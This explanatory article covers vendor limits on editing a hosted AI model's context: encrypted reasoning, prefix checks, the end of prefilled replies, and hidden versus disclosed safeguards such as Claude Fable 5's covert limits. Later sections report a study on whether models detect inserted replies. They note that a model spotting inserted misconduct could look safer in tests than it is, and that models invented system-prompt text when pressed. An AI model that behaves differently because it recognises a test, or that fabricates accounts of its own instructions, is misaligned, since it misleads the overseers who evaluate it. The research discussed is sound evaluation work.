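# Vendor limits on editing a hosted AI model's context, and what they mean for user control

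## What a hosted model is sent, and who can change it

A hosted AI model is a language model that runs on the computers of the company that sells access to it, called the vendor, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A developer is a customer who builds a product on the model through the vendor's programming interface (API), and an end user is anyone who uses that product. With every request, the model receives a context, which is everything it is given to work from: instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and its own earlier reasoning.

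For years, developers could rewrite almost any part of a hosted model's context between requests. Vendors have since restricted this. They return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and some reject requests in which the developer has written the start of the model's reply. Since August 2026, Anthropic has also rejected earlier reasoning on some models and accounts if anything before that reasoning has changed. How these limits affect developers and end users depends on how a request works.

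### A model without memory

In the ordinary API, the model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the developer's program stores a transcript, adds each new message to the end and sends the whole thing again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, a guide to the company's coding agent, says the model "doesn't remember anything between requests". OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless".

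Suppose a shop uses a hosted model to handle refunds. The developer writes a system prompt S, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. In it, the developer tells the model to refund faulty goods within 30 days of delivery and to pass anything above $200 to staff. The tool descriptions T cover two functions, one that looks up an order and one that pays out a refund. A customer writes in message u1 that a kettle arrived broken. The model produces reasoning r1, which the customer does not see, and a reply a1, which explains the return period and asks for the order number. The customer sends the number in u2. Three turns look like this:

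- Request 1: S, T, u1. The model returns r1, a1.
- Request 2: S, T, u1, r1, a1, u2. The model returns r2, a2.
- Request 3: S, T, u1, r1, a1, u2, r2, a2, u3. The model returns r3, a3.

Tool use adds requests inside a turn. When the model calls the tool that looks up the order, its output stops. The shop's program then runs the search and resends everything with the result added at the end. Here, a2 stands for all the readable material that the second turn adds after the customer's message, including the order record.

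The model processes all this as one long sequence. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that the company's servers put the tools first, then the system prompt, then the messages, so T actually comes before S. The context window limits the sequence's length, and at OpenAI it covers the input, the reasoning and the reply together.

Anthropic also returns the model's reasoning, in encrypted records called thinking blocks, which the developer sends back unchanged on later turns. On most recent Claude models, the earlier blocks stay in the context and the developer pays for them as input, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*; on older ones, the API discards them once the customer sends a new message. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that a vendor that keeps no lasting session sends its model's hidden reasoning to customers because the developer's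 program has to carry the transcript. Encryption lets the program carry the reasoning without being able to read or alter it.

Some newer interfaces keep the transcript on the vendor's servers, so the developer sends only the new message and an identifier for the earlier conversation. OpenAI began this shift in March 2025 with its Responses API, as VentureBeat reported, and Google followed. Google's *Interactions API* stores the history by default, though a developer can switch that off. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic's version, the message thread, is still in beta and expires five minutes after its last request, according to *Using the Messages API*.

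With stored history, the model still works from the earlier text rather than from any deeper kind of memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) in the chain as input. What changes in practice is who holds the copy. A shop that keeps its own transcript can change a sentence in it with a text editor, while one that holds only an identifier depends on the operations the vendor offers.

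### What a developer can do to the transcript

The table below lists the operations the shop's program could perform before its third request, leaving aside any vendor's restrictions. A prime marks changed text, and c is a summary.

| Operation | What the model receives | An ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|
| Append | S, T, u1, r1, a1, u2, r2, a2, u3 | The customer has written again |
| Rewrite | S, T, u1, r1, a1′, u2, r2, a2, u3 | a1 gave the wrong return period |
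| Delete | S, T, u1, r1, a1, u3 | The second turn contains a password |
| Branch | S, T, u1, r1, a1, u2′ | A test of another question from the same point |
| Compact | S, T, c, u3 | The transcript has grown long or expensive |
| Swap instructions | S′, T, u1, r1, a1, u2, r2, a2, u3 | The refund policy has changed |
| Change tools | S, T′, u1, r1, a1, u2, r2, a2, u3 | The shop now offers store credit |

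Compaction, which replaces older turns with a shorter version, is probably the most common of these after appending. A long transcript costs more, takes longer to process and eventually exceeds the context window. It can also make the answers worse. Anthropic's *Context editing* warns that irrelevant material weakens the model's focus. In the guide's example, a coding task has grown to nearly 100,000 tokens. The program asks the model to summarize the task, the progress so far, the discoveries and the next steps, then replaces the entire history with that summary, which is two or three thousand tokens long. The summary loses detail, so Anthropic advises against this method where a task needs exact recall of early details. A refund agent that needs to remember a delivery date would be such a case.

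A milder way to save space is to clear only old tool results. For example, the shop may no longer need the full order record once the refund has gone out. Anthropic's servers can automatically replace these results with placeholders, while the developer's copy stays complete.

Corrections differ because they aim to change the model's information about the past. Suppose a1 contains a promise of a 60-day return period, but the correct period is 30 days. The shop could append a correction or rewrite a1 to remove the mistake from the model's context. Anthropic generally allows such rewrites, and developers can supply earlier replies that Claude did not write. A rewrite gives the model a cleaner context, but it makes the transcript a less honest record if the customer read "60 days". The customer may well bring that figure up in u3, so an appended correction is better in that case. A rewrite does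 no such harm if the customer never saw the faulty reply.

The shop has less choice when a password has leaked, because appending "ignore the password above" leaves the password in every later request. A planted instruction, such as a line in the order's delivery notes telling the model to approve all refunds, would remain in the same way. An attacker puts such text where the model will read it as data and hopes the model obeys it. Deleting the text may not be enough, because the reasoning that followed may have repeated the password or adopted the instruction, and the shop cannot read that reasoning to check. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, therefore tells developers who remove secrets, personal data or injected text to remove every later thinking block as well. If the password came in u2, the shop has to remove r2 too. This advice would make sense even if Anthropic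 had no rule against mixing old reasoning with new text.

Instructions and tools also change for more routine reasons. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* lists several: a new constraint that arises partway through a session, a setting the user has toggled, a budget that is running low. The shop might withdraw the refund function after a fraud warning. It can edit S or T at the top or, on models that support it, append a system message further down with the new instruction or tool change. The later instruction overrides the earlier one from that point on. If the shop edits S, the old policy is gone and a1 may look like a mistake, whereas an appended change leaves the old policy visible in the context, along with the fact that a1 was correct when the model gave it.

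That difference matters most to someone testing the model. A developer may want to know whether the agent would still refuse a late refund after promising one. The direct test is to write the promise into a1, change nothing else and compare the answers. Branching is a related technique for trying several customer messages from the same starting point. Claude Code, for example, lets users rewind a conversation to an earlier turn, or copy it and continue separately.

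These operations differ technically in how they affect the prefix, meaning everything before a given point. The prefix of r1 is S, T, u1, and the prefix of r2 is S, T, u1, r1, a1, u2. Appending changes neither prefix. Branching doesn't either, because cutting off the end of a transcript leaves everything before the cut unchanged. Rewriting a1 changes the prefix of r2 but not that of r1, and replacing S or T changes both. Compaction in the table removes r1 and r2. A version that kept the second turn word for word would still change the prefix of r2.

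### Prompt caching

Developers cared about prefixes before any vendor checked them, because prefixes affected their bills. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the conversation runs to 100 turns. The last request contains 100,000 tokens, but all 100 requests together contain about 5 million. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so the input alone would cost about $20 without any saving.

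Prompt caching avoids most of this. The vendor stores the results of processing the start of a recent request, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model only has to process what comes after the stored part. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache and $5 per million written to it with the standard five-minute lifetime. Each use restarts the five minutes. If the cache never expires between requests, the same hundred requests cost about $1.50.

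The match has to be exact, and the servers must reprocess everything from the first change onward. If the shop rewrites a1, they can reuse only S, T, u1 and r1. If the shop changes T, which comes first, they can reuse nothing. Changing one word in S on the hundredth turn would raise the input cost of that request from about two and a half cents to about fifty.

So caching already gives developers a reason to append to the context rather than edit it, without requiring them to. A request that misses the cache is slower and more expensive, but it still goes through with all its reasoning intact.

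### Who controls what

The shop's customer has the least control. She writes the u messages and reads the visible replies. She sees S, T and r only if the developer shows them to her, and she can edit an earlier message only if the developer has built a button for it. Anthropic says that when a system message and a user message conflict, its models give precedence to the system message, which comes from the developer. In a vendor's own app, the vendor is also the developer.

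The developer assembles the request and can, in principle, put anything in it, including words the customer never wrote. A shop could change u1 so that the customer appears to have accepted store credit. Giving developers more freedom therefore doesn't always give end users more, although a customer who wants her password deleted depends on the shop being able to delete it.

The vendor decides which requests its servers accept and what they send back. It can restrict three separate things.

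The shop holds r1 and r2 but cannot read them. Claude's thinking blocks come with a summary of the reasoning or, by default on the newest models, no readable text. Compaction can have the same effect on a whole history. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in a form the developer cannot read.

The shop cannot write its own r1, because the API verifies that a thinking block came from Claude. Newer Claude models also do not accept a prefill, the opening words of a reply that the developer supplies for the model to continue.

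The shop may be allowed to write a1′ and to send r2, but not to combine them by sending r2 after a1′. Anthropic's prefix check imposes this limit by testing whether the text before a thinking block is the same as when the model produced it. Anthropic states in a help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, that the check is meant to hinder distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Vendors object to distillation done without their permission.

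A limit on combining, unlike a ban on editing, still lets a developer correct the transcript. Suppose again that the shop corrects the return period in a1. On a model with the prefix check, r1 remains valid and r2 does not. The API may reject the request with an error, but the developer can choose to have r2 dropped instead, and then the model answers from the corrected text. Because the shop could never read r2, it can't tell how much of the agent's work on the case was lost with it.

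## Instructions and changes that the vendor controls

The shop in the refund example writes its own system prompt because it uses the API. In ChatGPT or the Claude app, the vendor writes the prompt and can rewrite it whenever it wants the app to behave differently. Anthropic did this with a model it released in June 2026 as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the pair, records that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Updates to the app's system prompt largely dealt with this, while a fix through training had to wait for later models. A developer on the API who wanted the same improvement would have had to add instructions to S.

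It is harder to tell from outside whether vendors also add their own prompt to API requests. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green describes looking for one in May 2026 by inferring hidden text from how long the model reasoned about it. The method had recovered secrets that he planted in a prompt himself, but it found no real vendor prompts. Green concluded that neither Claude nor the GPT-5 models had a system prompt in API mode. Both models' replies still claimed that there was one, and included plausible invented text when he pushed, which is a reason not to trust a model's own account of its instructions. Because the method worked on the planted secrets, its failure to find a vendor prompt is fairly good evidence, though one person's weekend project can't rule out a short one. Green didn't test the vendors' web apps, where he is certain that prompts exist.

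### Rules that outrank the developer

Even when a vendor places no instructions above the developer's prompt, it can still limit the developer's control by training rules into the model. No one can delete these rules from the request because they are not part of its text.

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. It released the current version on 29 October 2026, together with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. The Wikipedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists five levels. Root instructions are at the top, and nobody can override them. Below them are system instructions, which OpenAI sets through system messages, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. At the bottom are guidelines, which are defaults for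 matters such as tone. Despite its name, the shop's system prompt ranks as a developer instruction.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous version and found the ranking essentially unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of root instructions. OpenAI moved one rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from root to user level, so a customer can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though it may change little in practice.

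Customers cannot override root-level or system-level rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes these rules as mostly prohibitions. They cover conduct that could contribute to a catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the ranking itself, and they include extra safeguards for users under 18. No wording in S should get the refund agent to help a customer build a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. The Spec discourages abuse, for example, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction overrides them, whereas tone can shift with the conversation.

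The Spec is a statement of intent, so a developer can't rely on it to predict what a particular model will do. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow it, because training can lag behind the text, miss rare situations or teach something nobody intended. The company also leaves most implementation details out of the document, so a developer whose request fails may not know whether training, a system message or a separate filter was the cause.

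OpenAI promises never to use system messages to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Users can't check this from a chat window. The promise also doesn't cover other ways of changing a model's answers, and those turned out to matter at Anthropic.

### Paying for an outside agent

A subscriber to a vendor's app can avoid the vendor's prompt by using someone else's agent, the program that writes the instructions, runs the tools and manages the transcript. Many Claude subscribers did this with OpenClaw, an open-source program that can keep agents running around the clock. From 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting them do it on their flat monthly fee. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) quotes the company's email telling subscribers that outside agents would "draw from extra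 usage instead of from your subscription".

Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that Anthropic still let outside agents use every Claude model, but subscribers had to pay by use, through either the API or the extra-usage system. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. The credit would have covered little of the heaviest users' new costs. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put those at up to 50 times the previous monthly cost, or $1,000 a month on a $20 plan. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

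Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason for the change. He told subscribers that the plans "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. This is plausible, since an agent that runs all day uses far more computing power than a person typing questions, and it would explain the change even if Anthropic had no wish to control prompts. Still, subscribers who can't or won't pay more than the flat fee now have to use Anthropic's own products, with a prompt that Anthropic writes and a transcript that Anthropic's software manages.

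### Reasoning lost in Claude Code

That spring, many users of Claude Code thought the model had got worse. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote on GitHub that it could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Others suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power for a stronger model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, Anthropic denied this when asked about the complaints and pointed to a 6 March post about a change to the default level of reasoning.

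On 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes. One was a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resends that reasoning in sessions that have been idle for more than an hour. The cached copy of the conversation would have expired by then, so leaving out old reasoning would make the next request quicker and cheaper. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then resume sending the full history, but it kept clearing reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

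Suppose a programmer returned from lunch to a session with ten turns of work in it. The first request after the break was meant to carry only the latest block of reasoning, and later requests were meant to add new blocks to it. With the bug, every later request also kept only the latest block. If the programmer sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning from the current turn. As the work continued, the model had less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits faster, because each removal changed the transcript and caused a cache miss.

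Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, fifteen days after shipping it, and explained it publicly on 23 April. The company says it took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's staff. It had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

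The other two changes were deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. It told users through a message in the product, and they could switch back. Most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so disclosure evidently doesn't undo the effect of a default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

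The last change was a line in the system prompt, added on 16 April, that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and generally 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. A customer would have struggled to detect a drop this small. If the drop meant a fall in success from 60% to 57%, a customer would have needed to run about 4,200 tasks before the change and another 4,200 after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the drop from random variation.

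None of the three changes affected the API. A developer who ran a separate agent there, with its own prompt and transcript, kept the earlier reasoning and never received the line about word limits. Subscribers had to start paying extra for that independence on 4 April, while the bug was still active.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In its April account, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately gave some customers weaker answers without telling them.

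The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The company wrote that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and listed three possible methods: prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives; steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction; and a light form of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of the model's parameters. Only prompt modification edits the context. The other two methods change how the model responds to it, so even a perfect copy of the transcript would show nothing unusual.

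Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* noted that Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document. But Anthropic did not tell users whether the policy had affected a particular answer. An engineer who asked for help with a training system might have received a working but inferior design and blamed the model or the question.

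Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several of their responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do so. Howard's objection would apply equally to an open refusal, but Lambert and Ball also objected to the secrecy.

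In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz gives the argument for secrecy while rejecting the policy. If the model visibly refuses, people who want to get around the safeguard can keep rewording a request until it passes. The vendor then has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones, whereas a hidden limit can stay narrow. Mowshowitz nevertheless concludes that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less damage, because under the hidden policy anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning might suspect sabotage. That seems right, since the 0.03% figure counts only the requests that Anthropic meant to weaken, while every customer working near the subject had to wonder whether their answers were affected.

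Anthropic changed course within about two days. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the new version. Flagged requests in the Claude app now go to the latest Opus model, and the user gets a notice. In the ordinary API, the request fails by default and the developer receives a reason. The developer can choose to have another model answer instead, in which case the response shows the switch.

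The visible safeguards affect far more people than the hidden one was meant to, partly because they also cover cybersecurity, biology and distillation. Anthropic reported that, on a benchmark of 89 coding tasks, Fable 5 triggered a safety refusal in 20.9% of attempts and Opus 4.8 finished the work. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. This is a real drawback, but customers can see it and switch to another supplier.

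### How unequal the editing rights are

These cases differ in what the vendor intended and in what the customer could know.

| Case | Kind | Notice to customers | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules in the Model Spec | Policy | Published document | None on OpenAI's models |
| End of flat-rate use of outside agents | Policy | Email | Pay by use |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | Disclosed intervention | Message in the product | Change the setting |
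| Fable 5 requests sent to Opus | Disclosed intervention | Notice, or a reason for the refusal | Use another vendor's model |
| First Fable 5 limits on AI development | Undisclosed intervention | General warning in the system card, none with the answer | None for someone who didn't suspect it |
| Claude Code's repeated loss of reasoning | Fault | Explanation after the fix | A separate agent on the API |

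The planned clearing of reasoning in Claude Code doesn't fit neatly into one row. Anthropic meant to remove older reasoning after an idle hour, and only the repeated clearing was a bug. In its account, Anthropic mentions notifying users about the change in effort but not about the planned clearing.

A vendor can secretly change what the model works from, and Anthropic built and launched a system for doing so. In the Claude Code bug, reasoning disappeared for two weeks before even Anthropic knew why. Customers can still notice that something is wrong. Their reports led Anthropic to the Claude Code problems, as the company acknowledged when it thanked them, although many of them guessed the wrong cause.

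The second part is too strong. For example, the shop could make its customer appear to have accepted store credit, and a server that keeps no transcript would have no record to check this against. Green even replayed reasoning from one account in another without causing an error. But all of this text passes through the vendor's servers, where automated filters can examine it, and Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5. The vendor's customers can therefore mislead it about where some text came from, but they can't hide the text itself. They also can't change the training, the steering or the filters.

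OpenAI defends part of this inequality as the purpose of the system. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A rule against helping with weapons would be useless if customers could delete it. This justifies rules that customers cannot change, but not applying them in secret.

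Mowshowitz defends some secrecy with a better argument, that every AI company's training suppresses certain answers in ways users never see. But training affects everyone who uses the model, so outsiders can test for its effects and publish what they find. The first Fable 5 safeguard applied only to particular requests, so a tester whose questions didn't trigger it would have found nothing.

Anthropic responded to the Claude Code problems by promising to have more of its staff use the public version of the program, to run a broad set of tests on every model for each change to the system prompt, and to gradually release changes that might make the model less capable. These steps should catch a similar fault sooner, but they don't let customers see what the model received. A developer who uses the API and keeps a separate transcript has part of that record, which was enough to avoid all three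 problems in the spring. It would have helped little against Fable 5's first safeguard, because steering and fine-tuning don't change the transcript the developer sent.

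## Writing the model's words for it: the end of prefilled replies

Until early 2026, a developer using Claude through the API could write the first words of its reply, which developers call a prefill. The request ends with an unfinished message attributed to the model, and the model continues directly from there, according to Anthropic's API reference.

Suppose the shop wants the refund agent's decision in JSON, a text format that other programs can read, with fields for the order number, the amount and the decision. If the agent begins with "Here is my decision", the shop's program can't read the answer. So the developer starts a2 with an opening brace, the character that begins a JSON object, and ends the request there. The agent continues with the first field. The API returns only the continuation, so the program adds the brace back before reading it.

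This works because a language model produces text one token at a time, picking each token as a likely continuation of everything so far. The vendor's server adds markers to show where each speaker's turn starts and stops. An ordinary request ends just after the marker that opens the model's turn. With a prefill, the developer's words follow that marker and nothing closes the turn, so the model continues from them. If the prefill is an opening brace, for example, a field name is far more likely to come next than a polite introduction.

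An instruction such as "reply only in JSON" constrains the model less than a prefilled opening brace, since the model has to interpret the instruction and may neglect it late in a long conversation. The brace is already part of the answer, but it fixes only the beginning, so the agent could still leave out the amount or add a comment after the closing brace. Rewriting a1 differs from prefilling because a1 is a finished reply. The agent starts a new reply after it and can say that a1 was wrong, whereas a prefill can stop in the middle of a sentence that the model then completes.

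### From recommendation to error message

In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling as a "powerful technique" for fixing the format, skipping introductions and keeping the model in character. A longer version of the guide gave worked examples. In one, Claude had to extract the name, size, price and color of a smart-home device from a product description. Without a prefill, it put a sentence before the JSON and followed it with a list repeating the details and closing remarks, but when the reply was prefilled with an opening brace, it returned only the data. In another example, fifty turns into a role-play as Sherlock Holmes, Claude responded to a picture of a muddy shoe "as an AI assistant". Claude answered in character when the prefill contained Holmes's name in square brackets, but that version also used a role prompt, so it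 doesn't show how much the prefill contributed.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rejects any request that ends with a prefill, and so do the models that followed it. The developer gets an error message stating that the conversation must end with a user message.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* briefly explains that models have become so much better at following instructions that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". That explains why most developers could manage without prefill, but not why Anthropic removed it for the rest. The system card for Opus 4.6 mentions the removal in a footnote about Anthropic's automated safety audit, but gives no reason.

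Two other motives seem plausible. One is compatibility, since prefill never worked with extended thinking (the mode in which Claude reasons before it replies) and newer models such as Opus 5.5 always reason. But Opus 4.6 can also answer without extended thinking, so this conflict did not force Anthropic to act in February. The other motive is safety. The system card describes prefilling an unfinished reply as "more powerful" than inserting a complete one. Anthropic also told the model that scored the audit not to treat behavior after such a prefill as an opportunity for real-world misuse, since customers could no longer prefill replies. The removal therefore closed a route to misuse, whether or not that was Anthropic's purpose.

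### What replaced it

Anthropic offers a different substitute for each common use.

| Use of prefill | Anthropic's substitute | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Force JSON or another fixed format | Structured outputs | Little for simple formats; some rules need a separate check |
| Skip the introduction | An instruction to answer directly | Certainty: the program may still have to strip an introduction |
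| Resume an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of it and asks for the rest | An exact join between the two parts |
| Refresh the model's information in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's turn, or a tool that supplies the information | A reminder in the model's own voice |

Prefill can also weaken a model's refusals, and Anthropic now tells developers who used it against unnecessary ones that clear prompting should be enough.

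Structured outputs are the strongest of these substitutes. The developer sends a schema, which is a formal description of the fields and their types. The server turns it into a grammar, and at each step the model can choose only tokens that the grammar allows. The schema therefore controls the whole reply, not just one character as a prefilled brace does. The shop could count on getting an order number and a numeric amount.

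The shop could not use the schema to cap that amount at $200. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists minimum and maximum values and text length limits as unsupported, so the shop's program has to check the amount itself. A reply can also break the format if the model refuses the request or reaches the length limit. The feature doesn't work with citations, which would matter if the shop wanted each decision to cite a passage in its returns policy. The first request with a new schema takes longer, and changing the format discards the cached copy of the conversation.

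When a developer uses structured outputs, Claude also automatically receives an extra system prompt that explains the format, and the developer pays for its tokens. So Anthropic does put its own instructions into some API requests, in this case openly and at the developer's request.

Some developers controlled the format another way, by forcing the model to call a particular tool with set input fields. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists forced tool calls among the requests the model now rejects. The model can still call the tool, but the developer can only request this in the prompt.

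### What broke

In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had removed the feature without a deprecation period, in which old code keeps working while developers replace it. Developers with large programs had to find every prefill in them. ProAndMax published a wrapper that catches each prefill and turns it into a system prompt instruction to begin the reply with exactly those words. This stops the errors, and ProAndMax reports the same output as before. But the wrapper relies on the model obeying the instruction, whereas prefilling put the words in the reply directly.

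Other programs failed even though their developers may never have chosen to use prefill. A transcript can also end with the model's own message when, for example, an agent pauses and then resumes. Agno, which makes a framework for building agents, describes "silent failures or malformed requests" in such cases in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). In April it began automatically adding a user message whenever a conversation ended this way, which lets the request go through but means the model answers a message that no user wrote.

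End users were affected too. In June, a customer of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, posted a complaint titled *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reporting that over 70% of requests failed. The log contained the prefill error, and the customer could not tell whether the model's API or Google's tool had changed. The model had been out for four months by then, so a change in the tool seems more likely.

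The same confusion appears in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a forum post about Databricks, a data company that resells access to Claude. The poster, cormierjohn, had tried a prefill with Opus 4.7 and believed that Anthropic's own API still accepted it. A Databricks employee agreed and blamed Databricks' software, but Anthropic's documentation contradicts them both. The poster had been running a program that deleted prefills before forwarding each request. This avoids the error, but an application that relied on the prefill then gets worse answers with no warning.

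The ban applies only to a prefilled reply at the end of a request. The shop can alter or insert complete earlier replies as long as a user message follows, even on models with the prefix check, where an edit loses the later reasoning. This matters to researchers because many safety tests attribute to a model words it didn't write, then observe what it does next.

### Whether models notice inserted words

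Such tests may mislead if the model can tell that the words are not its own. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of this ability, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026). The study uses the term "prefill awareness" to cover complete replies inserted earlier in a conversation as well as prefills in the narrow sense.

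A model that rejects an inserted plan to take over the world may object to the plan without being aware that it was inserted. The researchers therefore used trivial choices, such as tea versus coffee or indie games versus blockbusters. GPT-5 generated the questions, and 1,527 remained after the team removed duplicates. Each model answered seven rephrasings of every question, and the team kept only the questions on which that model always chose the same side. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test.

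The team then inserted text arguing for or against the model's usual choice, in one of three places:

- In the reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence. Closed models such as Claude don't accept invented reasoning, so for them the text went into the visible reply, made to look like reasoning.
- At the start of the answer, as a prefill of about 25 words.
- In an earlier turn, as a complete reply. A user message then asked the model for its final choice.

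They measured two outcomes. Detection meant the model, when asked afterwards, said some of its earlier words were not its own. Resistance meant its final choice departed from the inserted argument, whether or not it flagged anything.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, and it never flagged an unedited conversation. The question used to measure detection was deliberately hard, because the model had to answer immediately, without reasoning. With the most favorable prompting, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions made to look like reasoning. Warning models in advance also raised detection, but it made them suspicious of genuine replies.

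Detection and resistance often came apart. The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

| Where the text went | Flagged it but followed it | Departed from it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Of the three types, Opus 4.5 flagged complete earlier replies least often, in about 9% of cases. They are also the only type that newer Claude models still accept. But in more than a quarter of cases, the model went back to its usual answer without saying so. A tester who only asked whether it had noticed anything would have missed this.

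When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but resisted it about as much as before. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. When it did, the odds of departing from the text were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher, depending on the model. So a model may return to indie games because it consistently prefers them, without recognizing that someone else wrote the case for blockbusters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a model is following its preference or has recognized the insertion.

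The evidence from realistic transcripts is harder to interpret. In one kind of safety test, researchers give a model a record in which it appears to have begun some seriously harmful action, and see whether it continues. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of these records. The test had no control group because the team had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving that badly, so nobody knows how often the model would have disowned its own misconduct.

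It may have. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned almost every transcript, including most of its own successful ones. Some models also relied on accidental formatting differences. The testing software had left hidden tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue. Removing the tags changed the results substantially.

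In a more controlled comparison, the team replaced single replies in otherwise identical conversations. Of 14 models, Opus 4.6 was best at detecting the replacements. Given a random original reply and a random replaced one, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. But when models were only asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned a replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

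### Tests that depend on inserted replies

Suppose the shop tests its agent by writing a promise of a late refund into a1, and the agent still refuses to pay. The agent may put the returns policy above its own promises, it may have recognized that it didn't write this one, or it may have returned to its usual answer without recognizing anything. The shop can learn how the agent would act after a real promise only if the first explanation is correct. In a safety test, the same ambiguity could make a dangerous model look safe, because a model that recognizes it didn't write the inserted misconduct may stop, even if it would have continued misconduct it had started itself.

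Wang and colleagues recommend that testers measure detection and resistance separately and make inserted text more realistic. Imitating the model's own style reduces detection, but it probably does little about silent reversion, which depends more on the text's argument than on its style. The shop could instead run the agent repeatedly until it makes the promise unprompted, then branch from there. That gives a genuine a1, but if the agent makes such a promise once in a thousand conversations, each test case takes about a thousand runs. Researchers insert examples of severe misconduct because they may never get a genuine one.

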